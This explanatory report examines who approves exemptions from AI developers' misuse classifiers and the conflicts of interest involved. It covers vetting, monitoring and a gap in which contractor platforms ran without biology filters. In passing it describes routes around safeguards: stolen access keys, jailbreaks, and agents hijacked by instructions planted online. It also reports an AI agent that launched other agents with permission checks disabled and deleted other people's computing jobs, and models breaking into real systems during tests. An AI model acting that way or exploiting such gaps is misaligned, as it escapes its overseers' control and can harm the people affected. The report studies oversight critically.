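# Who approves exemptions from AI misuse safeguards, and their conflicts of interest

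## What a safeguard exemption is and who decides on it

A safeguard exemption is a decision to switch off or loosen a restriction meant to prevent misuse of an AI model, for a named user, organisation or type of traffic. Companies that build or sell the most capable models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and Microsoft, restrict what those models will do in parts of biology, chemistry and computer security where a good answer could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers usually grant exemptions through trusted access programmes, in which vetted users apply for looser safeguards or for models with fewer restrictions. The trade publication R&D World dates the practice of holding the strongest models back for vetted partners to April 2026, though Anthropic was already granting narrower exemptions in May 2025.

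### Why developers block requests, and whom the blocks stop

The main tool is the misuse classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that could help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built an early set of these classifiers. Staff sorted uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but also related to weapons. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. The company aimed to block long chains of guidance on weapons and expected wrongful blocks to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

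A year later, Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with far wider blocks, covering almost all biology queries, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to an older model with weaker biology skills. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that researchers objected at once. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85% in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

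Better classifiers can reduce wrongful blocks but not eliminate them. Some of these blocks come from a safety margin, a band of requests that the developer blocks even though they are very probably harmless. Retraining can narrow that band. But other requests are identical whether the person asking is honest or dishonest. Anthropic gives the examples of live-vaccine makers, who have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on snake-venom toxins. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and argues that the harm does not lie in the content of such requests. A classifier that sees only the text cannot determine who is asking or why. People sometimes cannot either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers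 using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study its transmissibility and immune evasion, work that can have a legitimate purpose.

Safeguards also obstruct security staff, who have to attack a company's defences to test them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work in biology.

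An exemption supplies the missing information about the asker, and the underlying model may not change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the same model underlies Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted customers can use. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The approver is therefore giving access to abilities that the model already has and that the developer withholds from everyone else.

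### One decision from request to appeal

Staff in five functions at a developer could plausibly make some part of an exemption decision. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains on its programme pages how it pays or promotes these staff, so the table below is an inference from how software companies usually reward such jobs.

| Function | What it normally earns credit for | Likely lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
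| Safety research (measures dangerous abilities, builds classifiers) | Safeguards that survive attack | No, or a narrow yes |
| Trust and safety (enforces usage rules, investigates abuse) | Abuse caught, but also short queues and few wrongful blocks | Either way |
| Product | Usage, launches, fewer complaints | Yes |
| Sales and account management | New contracts and renewals, often through commission | Yes |
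| Legal | Low liability, no trouble with regulators | No, or a yes on protective terms |

The clearest public example of the sequence is Anthropic's route for security professionals, which the company describes in its *Cyber Verification Program*. An organisation first files a single application containing identity details, a description of its security work and an attestation about its own security controls. Independent researchers apply for themselves. Because the applicant writes the description, the file begins as a case for approval. A product team is probably responsible for the form. An account manager whose customer keeps getting blocked has good reason to suggest applying and to help with the wording, though this is a guess based on ordinary commercial behaviour, not something Anthropic describes.

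At intake, someone sorts the applications and asks for missing details. Anthropic aims to send a decision or a request for more information within seven business days, which gives whoever runs the queue a reason to move quickly. In an earlier version of its form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic turned away organisations on zero data retention (an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of prompts and answers) and referred them to their sales representative. This made a salesperson the contact for these cases, but it isn't evidence that the salesperson decided them.

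The main step is vetting, in which Anthropic looks at what the organisation does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, the legal environment it works in, including the risk that someone could compel access, and whom the work ultimately serves. It is more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic also uses this review to decide how much access to give. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and Anthropic places each applicant in the highest one that the information supports. The US government helps review organisations for Specialized Access, although members of Project Glasswing, an earlier restricted programme, move into that tier without a new approval for current models. Trust and safety staff are the natural choice for this work, with safety researchers advising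 on whether the described job needs the blocked ability.

The next step is approval by the person or team whose decision puts the exemption into effect. Little is public about who that is. Anthropic's programme page names no such team, but an email the company sent to an applicant at the firm Fintable on 2 September 2026, before the three tiers existed, is signed "Anthropic's Safeguards Team". In the email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic lifted default blocks on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) for one account, and only for the uses in the application. Ransomware development, mass data theft and the infrastructure for controlling hacked machines stayed blocked. The signature suggests that a trust and safety team made the decision. It is unknown whether anyone in sales or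 product could press for a different outcome.

OpenAI, whose cyber programme is called Daybreak, tells customers that a purchase or commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access. This rules out automatic approval for buyers, but a large contract could still help them in the review.

Lawyers are involved through the terms attached to an approval. In an addendum for approved customers, OpenAI requires them to cover its costs if a third party brings a claim over use of the access credentials in breach of the terms, and it lifts the usual limits on the customer's liability. It exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. The clause is sound from a legal department's point of view, and it makes approval cheaper for the company. But it does little about the harm itself, beyond giving the customer a reason to be careful.

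After an exemption is approved, someone still has to turn it on, and often the customer does this. On several cloud services, the customer's administrator turns on the approved access level for each linked account. Customers with a committed contract also deal with Anthropic's account team, which sends a form tying the cloud account to the contract. They get Mythos access after completing the form and accepting the marketplace offer. Commercial staff are therefore involved after approval but before use, apparently for billing, and Anthropic does not describe them as having a veto. At OpenAI, the looser setting stays off until a workspace or organisation owner enables it for chosen users or projects. These administrators and owners are not approvers in the sense used here, because they cannot create an exemption. However, they decide which individuals can use one, and the developer has vetted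 most of those individuals only through their employer.

Monitoring has to catch what vetting missed. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows from banks' money-laundering controls the reasoning that identity checks alone cannot detect a customer who drifts into misuse, and monitoring alone cannot tie misuse to a person. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic listed the exploitation of trusted users' exemptions as an unlikely route to a weapon. It also paid outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, particularly from exempted organisations. In its cyber programme, Anthropic requires data retention and, by default, human review of automated flags, and it may narrow or withdraw an exemption. Some customers, however, can use the looser safeguards with zero data retention until a replacement system is ready. This second exemption leaves later investigators with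 much less to examine. Trust and safety would normally run the monitoring, while sales would normally have secured the retention terms for the customer or at least heard the demand for them.

The last step is appeal. An approved user whose legitimate work is still blocked can send Anthropic a false-positive form, and a team reviews the block. For applicants it refuses, Anthropic lists the reasons an organisation may be ineligible but describes no appeal. A large customer could presumably ask its account manager to raise the matter internally, but an independent researcher has nobody to ask.

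### Decisions on criteria and decisions on applicants

The Fintable email concerned one account. Policy-level decisions set the criteria staff use for all such accounts, and different people may well make them. The August change to Fable 5's biology classifier was one such decision. Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, took comments from internal and external experts, and unblocked a large volume of requests for all users without anyone having to apply. Other policy-level decisions include the creation of three tiers and the provision in Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) that lets the company tailor use restrictions by contract for government customers.

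The distinction matters because commercial pressure can affect decisions at one level without being visible at the other. If an executive relaxes the criteria to win a market, a reviewer may still apply them honestly, and no individual file will show a problem. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic allowed exemptions where users' "legitimate business needs require this". Whoever decides what counts as a business need has more influence than whoever checks an applicant's paperwork. The boundary between the levels is also less clear at the top end, where a rule written for a class of customers may cover only one.

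Different people probably set the criteria for exemptions and decide individual applications. The criteria affect the launch schedule and the classifiers and raise legal questions, so product leaders, safety researchers and lawyers all have reason to be involved, and senior management can settle their disagreements. Individual applications are numerous and need a team to work through the queue. None of the programme pages from Anthropic or OpenAI confirms this division.

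### Stakes, escalation and review

An approver has a conflict of interest when they or their employer stand to gain from a particular decision, whether or not it is the right one. Saying so is not an accusation, because an approver with a conflict may still decide every case correctly.

An exemption can benefit individual employees or the company, and the two kinds of gain call for different remedies. A salesperson on commission has a direct personal stake, since a single approval might trigger a payment. Equity is a less direct but more widespread stake, because AI companies commonly pay staff, including safety staff, partly in shares. One approval will barely change the value of anyone's shares, but a policy-level decision that opens a whole industry might have a larger effect. The company gains revenue even if nobody involved earns a bonus. Anthropic charges from $8 per million input tokens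 and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2 (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). Customers would have spent some of that money on a restricted model anyway, so the company's gain is the revenue from extra use and from customers who would otherwise have left for a competitor.

Taking sales staff out of the decision removes the influence of their commissions, but the company still earns revenue from approving exemptions. It also has a real incentive to refuse risky requests, because a catastrophe traced to an exempted customer could ruin it. That incentive is weakened, though, because the revenue arrives every month from an identifiable customer, while the harm is improbable in any one case, may come years later, and would fall mostly on outsiders.

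Escalation means passing a disputed or high-risk case to someone with more authority. It helps when the first reviewer lacks expertise or the confidence to refuse an important client. It does not by itself reduce a conflict of interest, since a chief executive is more directly responsible for revenue than a trust and safety analyst. Independent review means that someone who neither reports to the approver nor gains from the approval examines exemption decisions. A second team in the same company can report to someone else but will find it hard to avoid gaining from the approval. The US government's role in Specialized Access comes closer to independent review, at least where no government agency wants the access for itself.

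Four questions follow for any exemption, whichever company grants it:

1. Who approves? A useful answer names a role or team for the single case and another for the criteria, if they differ.
2. What do they gain from a yes? This takes in the approver's own pay and shares as well as the employer's revenue.
3. Where do disputes go? A refused applicant and an employee who thinks an approval was reckless both need a route, and it may not be the same one.
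4. Who checks? The reviewer has to see actual decisions, including approvals that nobody disputed, and has to be free of the approver's chain of command and of any share in the proceeds.

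## Anthropic's exemptions for biology customers

Anthropic was planning for exemptions seven months before its first biology classifier went live. In October 2024, it published a non-binding sketch of the safeguards it meant to build for more dangerous models. The sketch is still on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need as their abilities grow (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic expected that some partners would need looser safeguards, and gave safety testing as its only example. It proposed to check how trustworthy these partners were overall and how beneficial their planned use would be. It called this vetting a "compensating control", an auditing term for a measure that makes up for a missing one. All its later exemptions also rely on vetting in place of a classifier.

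### From public benefit to business need

By May 2025, when the classifiers went live with Claude Opus 4, the test for an exemption had become whether the user had a legitimate business need. Anthropic wrote in its safeguards report that month that staff manually vetted these users, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected its information. In the companion report on activating the new protections, Anthropic limited access to organisations that already had "an established relationship" with it and a history of following its usage policy. Approved users were exempt only from certain classifier actions, and Anthropic could switch the classifiers back on if it found misuse or work outside the agreed scope.

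The criteria no longer included the benefit of the work. A test of business need can give a different answer from a test of public benefit. A firm that makes botulinum toxin for wrinkle treatments has an obvious business need to discuss a dangerous toxin but only a modest claim to public benefit. A volunteer group tracking an outbreak is in the opposite position. Perhaps the change made little difference in practice, since a vaccine maker has a business need and also does good, and a reviewer would presumably notice both.

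Anthropic also had a safety reason for granting exemptions. It was worried about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, but expected fairly weak demand for them, partly because the classifiers covered a narrow field and partly because people with a legitimate use could apply for an exemption instead. This reasoning is fair, and it gives even a safety researcher with no interest in sales some reason to approve exemptions.

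### One customer with up to 10,000 exemptions

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* gave the first figures on exemptions. An unnamed "major life sciences company" could use up to 10,000. Users of Claude Gov, Anthropic's product for classified US government networks, had no numerical limit. All other exemptions covered a few hundred people. The February count was incomplete, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), because the company had not considered the platforms on which some 50,000 contractors used its models without biology filters.

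The 10,000 figure is a ceiling, and Anthropic does not say how many exemptions are in use. If the customer used its full allowance, with one exemption per employee, it would hold more than 90% of customer exemptions outside government. Approving this application therefore probably mattered more for safety than approving all the others. Although the decision concerned a single applicant, its effects were closer to those of a policy-level decision. It would be surprising if a junior reviewer had made it alone, though Anthropic does not say who made it.

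Since 19 November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees at large organisations. Before that, it could exempt an entire organisation. It still reviews security for the whole organisation, but limits access to employees who "demonstrably require it".

The change matters because the risk grows with the number of exempt people, whatever the risk per person. If, for illustration, each exempt person had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting their access fall into the hands of someone who wants a weapon, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 3% with 300 exempt people and about 63% with 10,000. The true rate is unknown and probably far lower, since most people who steal access keys want free computing or data.

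Anthropic does not explain who decides whether an employee needs access. It could check each employee itself, but at 15 minutes per person, 10,000 checks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for a full-time reviewer. More likely, the customer nominates its own staff and Anthropic accepts the list or checks a sample. The customer's managers, who have research deadlines to meet, would then make most of the individual decisions.

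Also in November 2025, Anthropic added criteria for judging whether an organisation's activities, or its intended use of Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. The earlier published tests covered the customer's identity, security, record and need, but not the danger of its research. A respectable institute that makes viruses more transmissible in order to study them could have passed every test. Anthropic has redacted part of its explanation. Outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result on the new criteria blocks an application or whether reviewers weigh it against the business need.

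### Programmes for life scientists since mid-2026

The number of possible applicants rose sharply in mid-2026. Most biologists never needed an exemption under the narrow classifiers of 2025. Once Anthropic blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5, a large part of the profession had a business need for one, so requiring a business need no longer excluded many people. An exemption also became more useful to someone planning misuse, because Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

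Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026) announced that the company was working with the US government on a programme to give life sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models, and that the first participants had already enrolled. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (September 2026), an article by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes what is apparently the same programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, as an invite-only beta. Anthropic now tells researchers that they can apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2.

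While the programme was invite-only, whoever chose the invitees screened customers before any reviewer did. Anthropic has not published how it chose them. Account managers would know which customers were complaining about blocks, and the company's biologists would know which laboratories did serious work, so the two groups would probably have suggested different names. The cyber programme, by contrast, was open to applications.

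Some biology exemptions may go to people who pay Anthropic very little. In *Rare disease research grants*, Anthropic offered researchers free credits and said that projects likely to run into its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". One featured user is a small nonprofit studying diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 50,000 births. This is evidence that exemptions don't depend only on revenue, but the wording commits Anthropic to little, and the company doesn't say how many grant holders received an exemption.

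Biology customers also seem to face stricter record-keeping terms than some security customers. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default. It mentions only the cyber programme in its temporary concession for customers with zero data retention.

### Which team approves

Anthropic does not say who approves biology exemptions in its May 2025 reports, in the access-control sections of the February 2026 Risk Report or on the Mythos product page. It writes that "we" vet users, which could mean a trust and safety analyst, a committee or an executive.

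Anthropic's help pages also leave this unclear. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises developers whose requests trigger the filters to rephrase them, switch to an older model or contact the API support team (the API lets customers' software call the model). Support staff use these complaints to improve the filters, but nothing in this advice suggests that they can grant an exemption.

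The Safeguards Team is the most likely approver, because it signed the cyber approval sent to Fintable and biology vetting covers similar ground. But a contract covering 10,000 people could easily have gone to more senior staff. Sales may also have a role, because customers need an established relationship with Anthropic and account managers know much of a customer's history with the company and what the customer does. They could supply evidence for an approval without voting on it.

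### Whether vetting gives the same protection

The Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to set criteria for giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic also had to show that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance", for instance through some combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response.

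Anthropic judged for itself that it had met this condition. A table in its safeguards report matches each requirement to evidence, and the entry for trusted users points to a section called "Access Controls". The public version of that section is two sentences long, in which Anthropic allows exemptions for business needs and states that it vets the users manually. In the companion report, Anthropic claimed to have met the goal of establishing criteria, which is only half of the condition. It published no comparison of the protection that vetting and the classifier provide, though the unredacted report may contain one.

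The evidence for the classifiers was much better than the evidence for vetting. Anthropic ran a public challenge against an earlier classifier for chemical weapons, and of the 339 people who got past it on the first question, only four managed all eight. It then tested the biology classifiers it was about to release on 10,000 examples built from known jailbreaks, and they blocked 99.7%. Anthropic published nothing similar for vetting, such as the share of applications it refused or the result of a trial in which testers posed as a legitimate laboratory. Such a trial would take little effort compared with the classifier work.

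Someone who wants a weapon could win approval as a trusted customer or exploit a real one, for example by stealing its access key. Anthropic argues that vetting hinders the first, and that security requirements, monitoring of customers' usage and a watch for leaked keys hinder both to varying degrees. In May 2025 the company concluded that these were "significant obstacles" and that abuse was unlikely. It had adopted significant obstacles as its general standard because it thought nobody could put a reliable number on the risk. That standard is reasonable for the safeguards as a whole, but the condition for trusted users was comparative, and a significant obstacle can still be weaker than the classifier it replaces.

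By February 2026, Anthropic had softened its conclusion to "unlikely, though not implausible". It expected to grant more exemptions over time and acknowledged that its process needed to keep improving.

The argument is strongest for impostors, who would have to run a credible organisation, secure its systems and behave well long enough to build up a record. It is weaker for stolen keys, because the outside firms that watch forums and black markets can find a key that someone advertises but will usually miss one that a thief uses quietly. It barely applies to a dishonest employee at an approved company, whose employer and account are both genuine.

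For those last two cases, Anthropic depends on monitoring. In the February report, it said it had put less emphasis on offline monitoring, a slower and more thorough scan of conversations after they happen, because the results weren't actionable enough. The same report still lists ongoing monitoring of trusted customers among Anthropic's defences. These statements are compatible because the offline system was mainly a tool for finding jailbreaks, and exempt customers may have their own arrangement. Anthropic doesn't describe any such arrangement. Monitoring matters more for these customers than for anyone else because, with the classifier off, the main barrier to a harmful answer is the model's training to refuse. Anthropic accepts that well-known jailbreaks can defeat such training in most of today's models.

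An abused exemption could also be more useful to an attacker than a typical jailbreak. Anthropic worries most about methods that leave the model's abilities intact and work across many questions, because it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Most jailbreaks it has found make the model's answers worse, whereas an exemption doesn't and can last for months. Limits on an exemption's scope help only if they exclude the questions an attacker would ask.

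If the assumption about weeks or months holds, a monitoring team has time to notice a pattern and switch the classifiers back on. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts the assumption because someone may be stuck at a single step and need only one good answer. Mowshowitz also suspects that a person who claims to have beaten the classifiers will quite often have gone around them through a gap. A stolen exemption would be one such gap.

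In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered a newer version of the problem, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An AI agent with an exemption and broad internet access might come across instructions an attacker has planted online and do weapons-related work for the attacker. Anthropic rated it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get meaningful help this way. It reasoned that anyone who could reliably hijack agents would already be doing so to get free computing for ordinary jobs, and no large operation of that kind is known. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but it is less convincing for an attacker who needs only one exempt agent and has no interest in reselling computing.

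The August report also gave a reason to trust the February conclusions less. After finding the gap on its contractor platforms, Anthropic raised its February rating for the risk from known biological and chemical weapons from very low to low, as The Next Web reported, and considered other gaps more likely than before. Such gaps matter because an argument that relies on vetting customers holds only if the company knows who is exempt.

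Outside reviewers have examined related parts of the case. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk in that area, but it did not cover biology exemptions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, came closer. It read an unredacted version of the chemical and biological assessment and 110 pages of further material, according to IntuitionLabs, and found that the safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts in its benchmark. That figure measures how well the safeguards work when they are on, so it can't show how well Anthropic chooses which customers to exempt.

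Several of the February redactions concern this subject. Anthropic withheld details of the manual vetting, the few hundred other exempt users and the new harm criteria, as well as one entire item in its list of changes. It cited public safety, which is a good reason to hide the precise criteria, since an impostor could write an application to fit them. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which team approves exemptions, how many applications it refuses or how often it withdraws an exemption. Anthropic already publishes selected cases of misuse in its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), and it could publish exemption totals with less risk.

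### What the criteria do to the approver's neutrality

A business need is easy to show, because a customer whose work keeps triggering the classifier has one almost by definition, and the customer is also the main source of information about it. The word "require" could make the test stricter if reviewers asked whether the customer could do the same work with an older model or a narrower exemption. Anthropic has not published whether they ask this. If they don't, the approver starts from the customer's problem and needs a reason to refuse the exemption.

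Requiring an established relationship is more useful, because a long record is difficult to fake. But the customers Anthropic knows most about will often be those that have spent the most, so it tends to have the best evidence for approving the customers whose revenue it would least want to lose. Even an honest approver may find it hard to judge that evidence without being influenced by the revenue. The requirement also disadvantages new biotech firms and small public laboratories, which can be safe and still have no record to show.

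A clean record is also limited evidence. It shows that the customer pays its bills, follows the rules in ordinary work and hasn't tried hard to get around the classifiers. It doesn't show how the customer's staff will behave once the classifiers are off, because the customer built the record while they were on, when the system would have blocked the most dangerous requests anyway. Only monitoring after approval can provide evidence of that behavior.

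Anthropic had a growing commercial interest in biology customers while it was revising the exemption process. *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences for research using AI* (Cone, 2025) reports that the company's head of biology, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, called the field "a big investment area" when the service launched in October 2025. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude for Life Science Teams*, carries endorsements from customers in the industry. If Anthropic refused an exemption, it could therefore lose a customer's endorsement as well as a contract.

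Within about a month of that launch, however, Anthropic made approval harder by narrowing exemptions in large organisations and adding the harm criteria, so the timing does not support sales pressure as a simple explanation. Those criteria also give an approver something to weigh against a customer's business need. How much they help depends on whether the person applying them can refuse a customer with 10,000 seats, and Anthropic has published no example of a refusal on those grounds.

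## Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran without biology filters

For eleven months, about 50,000 contractors outside Anthropic could use its models with no biology classifier running, and none of them had gone through the customer vetting process. They worked on the company's human-feedback platforms, where they conversed with a model and judged its answers for use in training. Anthropic first released models with blocking biology classifiers in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms until April 2026. That traffic came to about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, and The Next Web gave the fullest account of it.

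The vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, unlike workers who only rate a fixed set of answers and have little chance to ask for anything. These contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over the period, or eight a day.

### How one setting removed both blocking and logging

The cause was a flag, a label that determines how software handles a request. This flag stopped the classifiers from blocking, and Anthropic meant it only for internal use. Developers have good reasons to want such a setting. For example, safety researchers need to see what a model will say about pathogens without safeguards. But requests from the feedback platforms also carried the flag, so the classifiers didn't block vendors' workers either.

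The flag also switched off logging. A classifier that doesn't block a request can still record that it looked dangerous, so that staff can follow up later. On these platforms, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", in Anthropic's words. The company kept the conversations, but nobody had a reason to open them. Reviewers couldn't tell a platform with broken logging from one where nobody had asked anything dangerous. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's monitoring failures, recommends separating logging from blocking, so that logging continues even when blocking is off.

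This loosened a misuse safeguard for one type of traffic, which in effect exempted anyone who got a job with a vendor. The exemption was looser than those Anthropic was granting to life sciences customers, who had to show a business need and whose usage Anthropic said it monitored. In November 2025, when Anthropic began limiting exemptions at large customers to employees who needed them, the contractors had had theirs for six months.

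The models were still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but this was a weak barrier for contractors doing red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), because their job was to get past refusals.

### Who approved it, and who screened the workers

It is unclear whether anyone approved this exemption. Neither The Next Web nor the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, names anyone who approved it or was responsible for the setting.

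The evidence suggests that nobody made a deliberate decision about biology. Anthropic intended the flag for internal use, and it now says its February 2026 Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If a safety team had weighed the danger and granted an exemption, the report would probably have covered the platforms. More likely, someone labelled them as internal for another reason, perhaps because contractors needed to work with unreleased models, and the exemption came with the label. Someone may instead have known the classifiers were off and thought of contractors as staff. A technical check would address an accident, but if someone chose to leave the classifiers off, the remedy is a rule about who is allowed to make that choice.

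Responsibility may have been just as unclear inside the company. Presumably one team maintained the flag, another ran the feedback platforms, and the safeguards staff handled the classifiers. Each could have assumed that another had checked how the three worked together. Anthropic described this kind of confusion in another incident from the same report, when filters failed to keep certain transcripts out of its training data. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributed the failure partly to poor communication between teams about what the filters were supposed to do.

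Anthropic left the screening of workers to its outside vendors, and says many of them ran checks too weak to keep out even someone in its CB-1 category. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, not novel ones, and mainly concerns people with modest resources, because Anthropic assumes that a well-resourced group could make such weapons without AI. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance in red-teaming. By contrast, an impostor applying as a customer would have needed a credible organisation and a record with Anthropic.

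Vendors had little reason to screen workers more strictly on their own initiative. A firm that supplies labour presumably earns more when it fills positions quickly, and it would face few of the consequences if one of its workers misused a model. A vendor is unlikely to look for would-be weapon makers unless the client asks.

A conflict of interest can arise over an exemption that brings in no revenue. No customer was paying Anthropic for the contractors' access, so sales pressure can't explain the exemption. But whoever ran the feedback work gained from having the classifiers off, since a blocked conversation interrupts a worker and probably yields less useful training data.

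Separately, in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had gained unauthorised access to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### What the later review found

After learning of the gap, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent in the conversations it had kept from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and nearly all the others came from red-teaming exercises.

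| Source of the transcript | Flagged as high risk | Number that staff read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other work on the platforms | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

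The review is good evidence against open misuse. A capable model would recognise a plain request for help making a pathogen more dangerous, and Anthropic screened every message. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, so the most likely number of them among 50,000 contractors was zero even before the review.

The result is much weaker evidence about the red-teamers, because staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from their work, even though Anthropic had identified red-teaming as a plausible way for an attacker to gain access. Even if about 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had a roughly 5% chance of missing them all. Reading the rest would have been of limited help, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, and a sincere request can look exactly like an assigned one. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need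 to compare the conversations with each worker's assignments and look for someone who kept returning to one pathogen without being told to.

The first stage of the review could also have missed cases. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, tested a different Anthropic method, in which the model that held a conversation judges whether it was safe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the Sonnet 5 screen performed similarly on serious cases, it would have missed about one in seventeen of them. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the two methods differ and the stronger classifier also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale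 misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

A person can also spread a project over many harmless-looking conversations. Anthropic uses this argument to defend keeping customers' data for 30 days. As the security blogger explains Anthropic's reasoning, work on a biological weapon may involve no single request that looks harmful, and the pattern appears only when someone puts the requests together. The same reasoning weakens the reassurance that Anthropic draws from short conversations. Anthropic expects an attacker to need repeated help over weeks, but an average contractor had 2,700 exchanges, and nothing prevented someone from continuing a project in a new conversation. Mowshowitz's objection that a single good answer might be enough would weaken the reassurance further. Screening each worker's whole history would be a stronger test than screening messages or conversations separately.

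A retrospective review also depends on finding all the relevant records, and Anthropic failed to do this in another investigation the same summer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million picked out by a first pass, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search makes the final result much more credible, and it suggests that a second pass over the contractor conversations, with a different model or different instructions, would be practical.

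Anthropic designed this review, ran it with its own model and had its own staff judge the results. METR examined part of the August Risk Report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions, so the biology gap was outside its scope.

### Why Anthropic corrected its February rating

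Anthropic's contractor platforms had been running without biology filters for about nine months when the company published its February rating of "very low" for known biological and chemical weapons. It raised the rating to "low" in August.

The gap very probably did no harm, but the rating also depends on how well Anthropic knows its own systems, and the discovery gave reason to doubt that knowledge. A safeguard the company believed to be in place had been missing for most of a year, on a platform its risk assessment had left out. Anthropic wrote that it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this should be the main worry, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a great many conversations.

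Mowshowitz points out that the boundaries between "very low", "low" and "medium" don't seem to be strictly defined, so moving up one step can't be converted into a probability. The direction of the correction is more informative than its size, because it means Anthropic's February argument depended on a false assumption about its own operations.

The correction also came late. In February, Anthropic said it expected to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It closed the gap in April but did not publish the correction until the next report in August, so for about four months the public rating did not reflect a failure that Anthropic had already fixed. A short notice in April could have corrected the record without waiting for the full reassessment.

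Other incidents in the August report support Anthropic's suspicion that there are more gaps. The training-data filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. In another case, old instructions that nobody had revisited led an AI agent to launch other agents with permission checks switched off on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Monitoring did not cover those agents, and staff learned of them only because one deleted many of other people's computing jobs. The safeguard was of a different kind, but again a setting removed it, apparently without anyone deciding to remove it.

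### Exemptions that never reach an approver

While Anthropic was vetting customers and tightening its criteria for exemptions, unvetted contractors outnumbered vetted users outside government by roughly five to one, even assuming its largest life sciences customer used all 10,000 of its exemptions. An approver who was more senior or had no stake in the outcome would not have changed the contractors' access, because nobody appears to have asked an approver whether to exempt them.

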